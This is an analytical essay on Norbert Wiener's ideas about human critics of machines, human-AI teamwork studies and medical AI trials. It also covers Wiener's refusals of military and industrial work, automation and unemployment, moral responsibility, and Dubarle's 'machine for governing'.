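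So Wiener added an expert human translator to act as critic and to teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. For each sentence, the machine could offer many versions that the grammar and dictionary allowed, and the critic would choose the one that best fitted the sense, so the machine did not have to deliver a finished text. In time the machine might learn enough to work without the critic, apart from an occasional refresher course.

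But Wiener immediately added that a translation office would still need an expert linguist whose judgement people could trust. The two remarks are compatible if a machine could learn to choose between versions as the expert would, while the expert remained responsible for noticing when its choices were no longer good enough.

### How much of the critic's job machines have taken

Wiener thought that a machine that let an expert handle more text was "the best that we can hope of mechanical translation", but he was too pessimistic. The organisers of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, have experts mark the errors in each system's output and in a human translation of the same text. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared the results. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best-placed human translations in the three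 language pairs came second, sixth and eighth.

Over the three years, between 19 and 87 per cent of the segments in the human translations contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. The machines therefore beat these particular translators, who may not have been the best available.

Experts still did the judging in those comparisons, but software now does much of it elsewhere. *COMET*, for example, is a neural network that learned from people's ratings to predict how they would score a translation. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) describes how quality-estimation software can sort translations by how much editing they need. The software can also pick the best of several candidates, a job Wiener had given to his critic.

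Software can judge about as well as a person and still not judge very well. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some rating tasks, language models agree with human raters as well as the raters agree with one another. But agreement varied widely between tasks and languages, and was sometimes low even between people. Kim and colleagues also found a serious weakness in the automatic metrics that score a translation by comparing it with a human one. When the researchers put wrong names into the human translations, none of the metrics handled the change reliably. In a ranking of nine translation systems, these errors reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

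Many translations now reach their readers without any critic. Nearly a third of the doctors in the discharge-note experiment used Google Translate at least once a month when writing such notes, and a doctor who cannot read the patient's language cannot check the result. *CHORUS* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with professional translators, argues for keeping a human expert for accountability as well as skill, because somebody has to answer for a bad translation even if such errors are rare.

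Wiener's teaching critic can be compared to the people whose ratings are used to train present-day language models, although he did not describe that method. These people see several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until that network scores its answers highly. As in Wiener's scheme, the machine offers alternatives, people choose among them, and the machine learns from their choices.

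Wiener, however, had in mind an expert whom the translation office trusted and who stayed on afterwards. Ratings usually come from many people, who differ in skill and leniency, and the network blends their preferences. Suppose five raters compare two translations. Three prefer the smoother one, and the other two, the only ones who can read the original, prefer the more accurate one. The network learns to favor smoothness, and it can then score millions of answers that no rater sees. Collecting new ratings would be the equivalent of Wiener's refresher course, but somebody has to notice that the machine needs one.

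### Diagnosis and invention

Wiener thought that this applied at least as strongly to medicine. A machine could pick out signs for the doctor to use, but there was no need for it to complete the diagnosis without him. He warned that a "closed, permanent policy" in a medical machine would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths.

"Closed" and "permanent" are separate faults. A program that diagnoses patients without a doctor is closed even if its makers retrain it every month, whereas a printed checklist that doctors have followed for thirty years is permanent even though they can overrule it at any time. Wiener's remedy of leaving the diagnosis to the doctor deals with the first fault, but it deals with the second only if doctors notice that diseases and treatments have changed and change the machine to match. He did say that people must work out "again and again" how to fit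 the machine to present conditions, and he extended the point to the aims of whole societies.

Performing and judging are furthest apart in invention, which Wiener had discussed with Gordon Raisbeck of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. An inventor has to ask what he can make and also how people can and will use it, and Wiener thought the second question was often harder. He called it a learning problem for the mechanical system and society together. For example, chemists could show in a laboratory that lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking, but even experts could not know the full damage to health until millions of people had driven on it for decades. Wiener saw the same difficulty in new weapons, whose value depends on tactics that develop along with them.

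### Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers have now done many of the studies of mixed systems that Wiener asked for. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

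People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the collection shows how this can happen. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks, and people made the final decision after seeing its answer. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the score people would get by tossing a coin whenever their own answer differed from the AI's.

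| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 64% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 77% |

People beat the coin by 13 points with the birds, but by only 5 with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. That supports Wiener's demand for an expert critic, but it also suggests the critic becomes less useful once the machine is better than he is.

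Most of these experiments did not divide the work as Wiener's rule suggests. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their four results averaged *g* = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the division might have helped a lot or done harm.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, from 171 results). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the gap to −0.20. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had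 better results, but they may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

People may also have done badly because the experiments gave them little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that most of them left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. It also finds tentative evidence that people and AI did better together in the studies that gave this feedback. Wiener's account of feedback would predict this, because a critic who never learns the outcome cannot correct a habit of trusting the machine too much or too little.

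Trials with doctors show much the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and scoring but gave doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants difficult kidney cases and counted an answer as correct if its top three diagnoses included the right one.

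| Trial | Participants | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | 50 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The 2-point gain in the 2024 trial could easily be due to chance. In the second trial, doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first. These scores did not differ significantly from each other or from the AI's score, which is 87 per cent in the detailed results and 90 per cent in the summary.

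In the kidney trial, the doctors missed many correct answers by rejecting the AI's good advice. They corrected themselves in only 85 of the 178 cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right. They resisted bad advice well, abandoning just one of 69 correct first answers after a wrong suggestion.

A second opinion is also less useful if it repeats the errors of the first. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI may rely on the same literature and conventional assumptions. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to assess each case before considering the doctor's answer, but judging from the transcripts, the answer seems to have influenced it anyway.

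On these written cases, Wiener's advice to let the doctor complete the diagnosis would often have made the diagnosis worse. Diagnosis is harder to test with real patients. In a written case, the relevant findings have already been collected, and the kidney cases each had a single known diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat the human comparison group in only 33 per cent of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. None of the trials lasted long enough to test a permanent policy, and all of them, including those where the AI performed best, needed people to decide which answers were right.

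### Who chooses the critic and the criterion

Researchers can settle the criterion before a trial begins, but in a hospital people may disagree about it. Suppose two machines screen the same patients for cancer. Machine A misses 5 cancers and raises 200 false alarms, while machine B misses 15 and raises 50. If one missed cancer is as bad as *k* false alarms, A does less harm when

5*k* + 200 < 15*k* + 50,

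which means when *k* is greater than 15. A patient, an insurer and a hospital short of staff for follow-up tests may each prefer a different value, and whoever has the authority to set it chooses the machine.

Choosing a critic raises the same problem. Wiener's criterion for a good translation is the reader's impression. In the discharge-note experiment, an English-speaking doctor decided whether a translation was good, and nobody asked a patient who would have to follow the instructions. Mehandru and colleagues had practical reasons to start with doctors, and said that helping patients was equally important. But a hospital that adopted the same arrangement would give doctors authority over a judgement that patients are better placed to make.

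Wiener wrote of "the purposes of man" as though people shared them, and he expected the translation office to have an expert whom everyone could trust. He thought machines that need a human arbiter have far more uses than those that can do without one, but he recognized that some tasks have no such expert, including atomic warfare, where "there are no experts".

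## Employers, workers, soldiers and responsibility for machines

In the late 1940s, Wiener had to decide whom to trust with his work. He turned down requests for help from an aircraft company and General Electric, then offered his help to a trade union.

### The missile letter

A research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee during the war. Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed that January as "A Scientist Rebels".

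Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this was no longer innocent. He believed that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He expected guided missiles to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and to protect nobody at home. This prediction was too sweeping, since guided missiles can also shoot down bombers, and Wiener's own wartime research had been meant to help do that.

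In the same letter, Wiener attacked military secrecy, which he thought would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He saw that withholding his own paper might look inconsistent, but his complaint was about who did the censoring: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

Wiener did not expect his protest to stop any missiles. The paper belonged to the government, and he conceded that the researcher could get it elsewhere with enough effort. He called the protest *pro forma* but was glad of the chance to raise the issue. He also promised not to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

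Noble reports in *Forces of Production*, a history of industrial automation, that in October 1945 Wiener drafted a letter resigning from MIT and leaving science altogether, but never sent it. After the missile request he withdrew from two meetings with military connections and took up medical work, especially on artificial limbs. He did no more military research, although by Noble's account MIT got over 90 per cent of its research support from the Department of Defense. Many colleagues thought he was eccentric. His old teacher Hardy had written in 1940 that real mathematics was a harmless occupation, and Wiener called that attitude "pure escapism".

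In *Pure Science*, a review of the letter in the socialist weekly *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener honest and courageous. But Fenwick thought the refusal was of limited use, and that people with lower moral standards had attacked it with more consistent logic.

The obvious objection to refusing is that somebody else will supply whatever one scientist withholds. That doesn't mean he should supply it himself, but it does mean that refusing alone does more for his conscience than for the people the missile could hit. Wiener came close to admitting this two years later.

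### The letter to Reuther

In the spring of 1949, two departments of General Electric invited Wiener to lecture to their engineers, and one of them also wanted advice on servomechanisms, devices that control movement by feedback. He refused both. According to Noble, he thought again about keeping quiet, but realised that this would not keep anyone else quiet. He had already approached a union researcher he knew and an official of the typographers' union, without success. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers.

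Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, wrote that he could have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer and connect it to photoelectric cells and thermometers for input and to rotating shafts for output. Other instruments would send the shafts' positions back to the computer. The same hardware could be switched between many jobs by changing only the program, which engineers then called "taping". Wiener expected this to lead to factories without employees, such as an automatic car assembly line. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or that large-scale unemployment might come within two if a war took workers into the services.

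Wiener asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to form a policy. He suggested that the union could get ahead of the corporations by helping to produce the machines and using the profits for the benefit of labour, or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed completely. Wiener promised to support either choice loyally and without payment, and offered to explain both the engineering and its social effects. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener said, he would probably have to look for an employer with a decent labour policy, though he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough.

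Wiener's offer of suppression was strange, because he warned in the same letter that the ideas were "very much in the air" and that others would soon have them. The plan for the union to make machines was more realistic but awkward, because the union would have earned its money by selling equipment that put workers out of jobs, quite possibly members of other unions. It would have needed some way to share the profits with those workers.

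Reuther responded to Wiener, and Noble (1995) lists an exchange between them among the appendices of *Progress without People*. SNAC's archive record *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952* describes a folder of correspondence from those years at Wayne State University. During the Korean War, Wiener warned Reuther that some businessmen and soldiers welcomed military spending as a chance to get rid of the unions, and that this could turn into fascism.

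The union adopted neither of Wiener's suggestions. In the mid-1950s, partly because automatic machines were spreading, it pressed the car makers for a guaranteed annual wage of 52 weeks' pay, with state unemployment benefits covering part of it. *The CIO Faces Automation* quotes Reuther's hope for "a stabilized reservoir of purchasing power" during the years of transition. Reuther had a policy, as Wiener had asked, but it left the employers in charge of the machines. Critics on the left complained that he would not support Ford workers who walked out over automation in 1954. Some trade unionists still prefer Wiener's first suggestion. A writer at Portside, a left-wing website, cites the letter in arguing that the labour movement should spend its own money to shape automation.

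### Competing with a slave

Wiener told Reuther that workers who compete with slaves, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slave labour. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whatever feelings it may or may not have. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". The argument has five premises, some of which he left unstated:

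| Premise | Wiener's support for it |
|---|---|
| Machines can do routine work in factories and offices. | Computers can already read instruments, make simple judgements and keep accounts. |
| They will be cheap. | Mass-produced parts could bring a factory's control computer down to a few thousand dollars. |
| The owner pays for a machine's purchase and upkeep but pays it no wages. | This is the comparison with a slave. |
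| Employers will use whatever labour is cheapest. | The timber and mining industries took their profits and left the public "to pick up the pieces". |
| Displaced workers will not find other work quickly. | The change may come suddenly, especially in a war. |

Suppose a machine costs $5,000, lasts five years, needs $1,000 a year for upkeep and replaces two workers who each earn $3,000 a year. It costs $2,000 a year, or $1,000 for each worker it replaces. The workers can keep their jobs only by accepting $1,000 a year each. If the price of the machine halves, they have to accept $750. Although nobody has enslaved them, the cost of the machine now limits what they can earn from this work.

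In an unpublished 1949 essay that the journalist John Markoff later described in the *New York Times*, Wiener went further and wrote that a routine factory worker might not be "worth hiring at any price". Even an unpaid worker on an assembly line takes up space, needs supervision and makes mistakes, and these can cost an employer more than the work is worth.

The comparison with slavery is less exact than Wiener claimed. An owner could move a slave from the field to the kitchen, while a machine competes with workers only at the tasks somebody has built and programmed it to do. Wiener accepted that machines would not take over all work. He did not expect them in the corner grocery or garage, where the business was too small to pay for them or the work too varied to program. He also thought the distances, crops and weather partly protected farm labourers.

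### The work that machines create

The strongest objection is that when a machine makes something cheaper, people may buy more of it, or spend what they save on other things that need human work. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 radios a week, and new machines allow 50 people to do it. If lower prices double sales, all 100 keep their jobs. If sales rise by only half, 75 do, and the other 25 need to find work elsewhere.

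In 1981 Arthur Samuel wrote that computers would be displacing many more office workers than factory hands "were it not for the insatiable demand for data processing". He also thought that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, underestimated how difficult it would be to connect computers to the physical world. Even menial factory jobs turned out to depend on vision in ways that engineers found hard to copy.

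Wiener did not discuss the objection at length, but his likely answer is fairly clear. He agreed that the end of repetitive work might be good in the long run and give people the leisure for a fuller life. He feared the "intermediate period", when people lose their jobs faster than new ones appear. He would probably have added that the new work helps only those who can do it. A machine that takes over all judgements "of a low level" can also take over the low-level judgements in a new industry, so a displaced clerk has to look for work that requires more skill than he had.

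Both sides of the argument over automation and jobs have used poor evidence. When the union leader George Meany called automation a curse, Time thought this strange in a country with 70 million people in work. That total does not measure how long displaced workers were unemployed or how much less they earned afterwards. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics said in 1979 that employment could rise as technology advanced, as long as demand grew. The magazine Science for the People replied that the economy was not growing, and cited a General Electric plant where new machines had cut one department by seven people without cutting production. The loss of seven jobs in one department does not show how automation affected employment across the economy.

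In 1949 Wiener forecast an unemployment crisis within ten to twenty years, or between 1959 and 1969. Over those years, annual unemployment in the United States ranged from 3.5 to 6.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. He was badly wrong, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* he still called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

Later writers have revived the forecast during bad years. Noble pointed out that average unemployment in Canada had risen every decade, from 2.7 per cent in the 1940s to about 11 per cent in the early 1990s, and blamed information technology. By 2000 Canadian unemployment had fallen to about 7 per cent, although computers had kept spreading. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman wrote in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) that his forecast was starting to come true. They cited the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew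 McAfee, who thought computers were destroying jobs faster than they created them. By 2019 American unemployment was below 4 per cent.

Brynjolfsson's recent work on AI gives a more mixed picture. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap compares two groups, so it can be larger than the share of jobs lost. If one group falls from 100 jobs to 89 while the other grows from 100 to 110, the gap is about 19 per cent, although the first group has lost only 11 per cent of its jobs. Still, one would expect such a gap if the slave-labour argument held for beginners, who often do the simpler parts of a job. The paper's other finding, that there has been no widespread displacement so far, is what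 one would expect if the objection were right.

According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, hard-headed businessmen were listening to Wiener within a few years of *Cybernetics*, and he was guest of honour at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management. In 1954 he wrote that two large meetings with managers had left him less pessimistic because many of them recognised a duty to use the machines for people's benefit, though he did not report anything they had done about it.

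### Gadget worshipers

Employers may want machines for reasons other than cost. The gadget worshiper Wiener described finds people too unreliable. He chooses meek subordinates, who work hard but show little initiative and are generally useless without him. He is delighted to learn that a machine can do some of their work and will not give him even "a questioning glance" when he does something shady.

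Wiener said he knew the type best from free enterprise but that it existed in communist countries too. He had also seen it in wartime science. Noble quotes Wiener's view that push-button warfare tempts people who are confident of their inventions and deeply distrust human beings.

Noble's history of machine tools gives some support to the idea that managers bought machines to gain control as well as to save money. A skilled machinist guides the cutting tool himself. Numerical control runs the tool from coded instructions, which moves many of his decisions to an office. Noble argues that managers wanted this partly to take skill and control away from the shop floor, and that the new equipment cost at least as much as the problem it was meant to solve. The Air Force paid for much of it. But managers also hoped to get rid of expensive special fittings, and a project can cost more than expected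 without anyone having a hidden motive.

Wiener used the old names "sorcery" and "simony" for misusing such machines. Simony is the buying and selling of church offices and the spiritual powers that go with them. It is named after Simon Magus, who in the Bible offers Saint Peter money for the power to work miracles. Wiener imagined that Simon was surprised and hurt when Peter refused, and said that inventors meet the same reaction when they refuse to sell to a captain of industry.

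Wiener's example of sorcery was the Black Mass. He explained that the sorcerer shares the orthodox belief that a priest can turn bread into the body of Christ, but wants to use the result for himself. The sin lies in misusing a good power. Wiener likewise considered the study of automata legitimate curiosity, and condemned only people who used automation for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war.

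The comparison is vivid but leaves out who decides which purposes are base. The Church had an answer for the Mass, but Wiener admitted that people might no longer feel bound to use their powers for the glory of God. Taken literally, his ban on personal profit would also condemn a baker who buys an oven with a timer. He can't have meant that, since he had offered to help a union make money from automatic machines. In 1954 he objected to using them "merely for profits", and this more moderate wording fits the rest of his writing much better.

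### Who is responsible

Wiener thought gadget worshipers also wanted to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, their superiors, or a device they did not fully understand but which had "a presumed objectivity". He admitted that this motive was harder to prove in any particular case.

A machine can make a manager's decisions seem objective. Suppose a firm has a computer rank 200 telephone staff by calls answered per hour, and dismisses the bottom 20. Even if the computer counts perfectly, a manager decided to count calls rather than solved problems, and to dismiss 20 people. If he tells the staff that the computer chose whom to dismiss, he hides both decisions.

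Wiener's other examples mostly involve no machine. One is a firing squad in which some of the rifles contain blanks. With five soldiers and one blank, each soldier has a four in five chance of having fired a real bullet, and afterwards he can hope that he did not. The blank makes it harder to know whose bullet killed the prisoner, but all five soldiers still agreed to shoot him. Each could also say that the prisoner would have died without his shot. If that were a good excuse, it would excuse all five, and nobody would be responsible for the death. The same objection applies to a scientist who helps with a missile because somebody else would have done so anyway.

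Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, claimed at his trial in Jerusalem that he had only obeyed orders. This defence treats responsibility as a fixed amount, so that the more his superiors had, the less he had. But a person who gives a criminal order and a person who knowingly carries it out can both be fully responsible, and involving more people does not reduce the guilt of either.

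Wiener also mentioned shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat first. He was less fair here, because drawing lots can do more than ease the sailors' consciences. It may be the only way to stop the strong from choosing the weak. It does not settle whether they may kill anyone, and they remain responsible for that. Similarly, an employer who uses a fixed formula to prevent favouritism is not evading responsibility as long as he is prepared to defend the formula and change it when it works badly.

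Wiener's last example was the official who "pushes the button in the next (and last) atomic war". He was sure that this official, whichever side he was on, would ease his conscience in the same way. Suppose a computer reports an attack and recommends a launch. If the official has the time and information to check the report but doesn't bother, he is still responsible, even if the computer makes that harder to see.

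But if the official has two minutes, no other source of information and strict orders to follow the computer, he is less responsible than someone who could have checked, though he still chose to obey. Much of the responsibility then belongs to the people who approved the arrangement, knowing that nobody could check the computer in time. We likewise blame a drunk driver for having driven, even if he was physically unable to brake soon enough.

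## Machines for governing and the self-regulation of society

Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book came out. He imagined a machine that could take over most of the decisions a state makes, and called it a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Dubarle (1907–1987) was a French Dominican friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic.

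Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and none in France. Dubarle probably relied on Wiener's book and a few magazine articles by French builders of calculating machines. He still thought the new machines were probably more important than the atomic bomb.

### What the machine would compute

Dubarle listed machines that already existed or soon might: a device that turns print into sound for the blind, a sorter of library references, the anti-aircraft predictor, a machine to run a postal-cheque office, and a chess player. All of them gather information and work it up into knowledge or a decision. He thought governing could become a larger job of the same kind:

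1. The machine collects data, for example on production and the market.
2. It combines the data with the average psychology of human beings to work out how the situation will probably develop.
3. It picks the most favourable decision, as a chess program picks a move.

Human affairs yield only probable values, but the anti-aircraft predictor had shown that a machine can work with those.

Wiener quoted the proposal at length in English. In the French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), the machine also allows for the *mesures* that one can take at a given moment, which Wiener's version turns into quantities that one can measure. Triclot reads *mesures* as policies, which fits the third step better, because a machine can't recommend a decision without comparing what would happen under several options.

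Dubarle based his third step on John von Neumann's theory of games, which studies what players should do when each player's result depends on the others' choices. The machine would make the state the shrewdest player in every game and the only coordinator of all the games. Suppose a merchant holds back grain until the price rises. A state that has forecast this can sell its own grain first and make him lose money. If it can defeat every plan he thinks of in this way, his best remaining choice is to follow the official plan, even without a threat. Dubarle described the choice as one between ruin and cooperation, without any violence from outside the game.

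He saw the attraction of such a machine, which might make up for the obvious inadequacy of ordinary politics, "for good or for evil". But he also feared a world state in which the statistical happiness of the masses required deliberate injustice, a world "worse than hell for every clear mind".

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. It would require collecting and processing an enormous amount of information quickly, and its forecasts would be unstable because the rules of human games are incomplete and change as the players react to the results. His example was the American presidential election of the previous month. George Gallup's last poll had put Thomas Dewey five points ahead of Harry Truman, who won by more than four.

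Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers would take the motorway if they heard no forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that share by 0.6 points. If the forecaster announces 80 per cent, only 80 − 0.6 × 80 = 32 per cent take it. If he announces 50 per cent, 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50 per cent take it, and he is right. So a published forecast can be correct, but the forecaster has to know the 0.6, and that number will change once drivers learn how he makes his forecasts.

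Dubarle thought the game could be stable under only two conditions. Either most players are ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, perhaps with some method of keeping them ignorant, or they have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a few arbitrarily privileged leaders. He called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he gave no mathematics for it, and some games are stable without either condition. Driving on the right, for example, is stable even though every driver understands the rule and none is privileged, because nobody gains by breaking it while others follow it. Dubarle's pessimism applies better to games in which somebody always gains by upsetting the arrangement.

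He ended by suggesting that the cybernetics teams recruit some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. By September 1950 he was more cautious. Triclot quotes him as writing in the review *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it. The 1948 article has been remembered longer, and the French collective Tiqqun used a sentence from it as an epigraph for *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*.

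### Wiener's answer

Wiener called Dubarle's review very penetrating but disagreed about the danger. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use machines like Dubarle's to control everyone else. He thought the machine itself was far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. Leaders might also do without the machines and govern by techniques just as "narrow and indifferent to human possibility". In *Cybernetics*, he had already written that there was "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society would outweigh what the new field added to the concentration of power.

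Wiener thought something like the machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War. It consisted of the theory of games and the group of policymakers who used it, whom he called machine-like. He suspected that the Russians had improved the method by allowing for their opponents' tiredness and other psychological limits. He gave little evidence for this, describing it as "rather in deed than in words" without listing the deeds.

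Wiener agreed that policymakers needed anthropologists and philosophers, because they had to know why they wanted to control people as well as how. He complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but little "know-what", by which he meant deciding what their purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and cared about its mechanism but not the music.

Wiener thought people were safe for the time being because the machine could not cope with the great range of human possibilities. In his view, it could dominate only a society in which individual differences had disappeared. This is too comforting, because individual differences can average out in a large population. If a million voters each choose independently between two candidates with equal probability, the total for either will typically differ from 500,000 by only about 500. A government can forecast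 the total without knowing anything about individual voters, much as an insurer forecasts deaths. Dubarle had a better reason for doubt, because he recognized that people respond to one another and to the forecast.

Governments also don't need forecasts to gain power from machines. In 1980 Lucien Kalfon, a French civil servant by training, wrote in *Le Monde* that the average French person appeared in 200 automated files. Each office saw one side of a person, and linking the files would combine them. He thought such machines made their owners more effective but no wiser, and that people who hid behind them were giving up their freedom. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of French anti-technology activists, reprinted his article in 2021 beside Dubarle's and argued that the machine now governed, because a green or red signal decided who could enter public places. But the French parliament had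 passed the law requiring health passes and the scanners only enforced it, which is much closer to Wiener's fear than to Dubarle's.

The game theory discussion in the revised edition of Wiener's book mentions developments of the 1950s, so at least that passage must date from the revision. The 1950 edition was blunter about who might misuse people. Steve Heims, in his introduction to the reprint, quotes its attack on organisations in which every order comes from above and nothing returns, an ideal Wiener attributed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". In engineering terms, such an organisation has no feedback. Wiener dedicated the first edition to a protest against this "inhuman use of human beings". The 1954 preface instead presents the book as a study of how the physicist Willard Gibbs's ideas about probability had changed science and people's attitude to life.

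### The town that does not know what its people know

Wiener did not think society could be left to regulate itself, even if a state can do harm by controlling people too well. In chapter VIII of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the body politic has an "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes". Feedback keeps a person's body temperature within a degree or so, but societies go through booms, slumps, revolutions and wars.

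His explanation starts from what a group can know, which he limited to information that changes one member's behaviour in a way that others notice and act on. A group can therefore know less than its members do. If a thousand people each see dead fish in the river and none mentions it, the town has learned nothing. Wiener suggested measuring a group's autonomy by comparing the number of decisions that enter it from outside with the number made within it, though he gave no figures for any actual group.

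Wiener thought small, settled communities regulate themselves fairly well. People see their neighbours' troubles, look after the roads and the unfortunate, and make life uncomfortable for anyone who habitually takes advantage of others. But in a large society, the rich can escape hunger through wealth, public opinion through privacy, and criticism through libel law and ownership of the press. Wiener considered control of the means of communication the most effective and important of the factors that work against homeostasis.

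Wiener described three pressures on newspapers, radio, films and publishing. Profitable media drive out less profitable ones. A small class of wealthy people owns the media, so the media express that class's opinions. Because the media lead to power, they also attract the people who most want it. A country newspaper could still send its own reporters round the villages for gossip, but it bought its national news and political opinions ready-made.

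Suppose a fuel merchant owns the thermometer in a heating system, and it reads 2 degrees low. A householder who sets the thermostat to 20 degrees will get 22 and a bigger bill, even though the furnace and the switch work perfectly. Wiener made much the same complaint about the press, and it led him to conclude that the state is "stupider than most of its components".

Wiener's evidence came from rather selective observation. The social pressure that drives out a cheat can also drive out someone whose religion the community disapproves of. Homeostasis preserves both good and bad arrangements, so a village may maintain an unjust system of land tenure by the same means as it maintains its roads.

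### Why Wiener thought markets do not settle

Wiener used game theory to reject the belief, held by many Americans, that free competition already provided homeostasis. In their view, buyers and sellers pursuing their own interests would bring prices into balance for the common good. Wiener wrote that with three or more players, the outcome is usually very unstable because players form coalitions and then betray them.

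Suppose three firms can share a profit of 100 if any two of them agree on how to divide it. A and B take 50 each. C then offers B 60 and keeps 40. A, now left with nothing, offers C 50, and B responds by offering A 60. No division can end this bargaining, because a division is safe from a new deal only if each pair of firms already has at least 100 between them. Adding up the three pairs counts every firm twice, so the firms would need at least 150 in total, and they have only 100.

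This is a good model of a price ring or a three-party parliament, but not of most markets. Suppose the owner of a horse will sell it for £200 or more, one buyer will pay up to £300 and another will pay up to £260. If the first buyer gets the horse for £270, no group of the three can arrange anything that all its members prefer. In 1963 the economists Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, under standard assumptions, as the number of traders grows, the outcomes that no coalition can upset narrow to those produced by competitive prices. Wiener's conclusion that "There is no homeostasis whatever" is therefore much too strong.

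Wiener could have made a better case from delayed feedback. Suppose farmers decide how much to plant from last year's price, and a price 10 per cent too high leads them to plant so much that the next year's price is 12 per cent too low. The errors in successive years are then 10, −12, 14.4 and −17.3 per cent, and they keep growing. If farmers react half as strongly, the errors are 10, −6, 3.6 and −2.2 per cent, and they die away. Whether a market regulates itself therefore depends on how strongly and how late people respond.

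Wiener admitted that the theory's perfectly intelligent and ruthless player was "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts". Real markets and elections also contain what he called fools, whose behaviour is about as predictable as a rat's in a maze, and knaves, who study the fools with opinion polls and radio ratings. He took comfort in knowing that nobody is entirely a fool or entirely a knave.

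### Against rigidity

A society with good feedback may still keep the wrong conditions stable. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that people must sooner or later reconsider the basis of any homeostasis. He cited the atomic bomb, population growth and the spread of medicine as changes that an old optimum had not taken into account.

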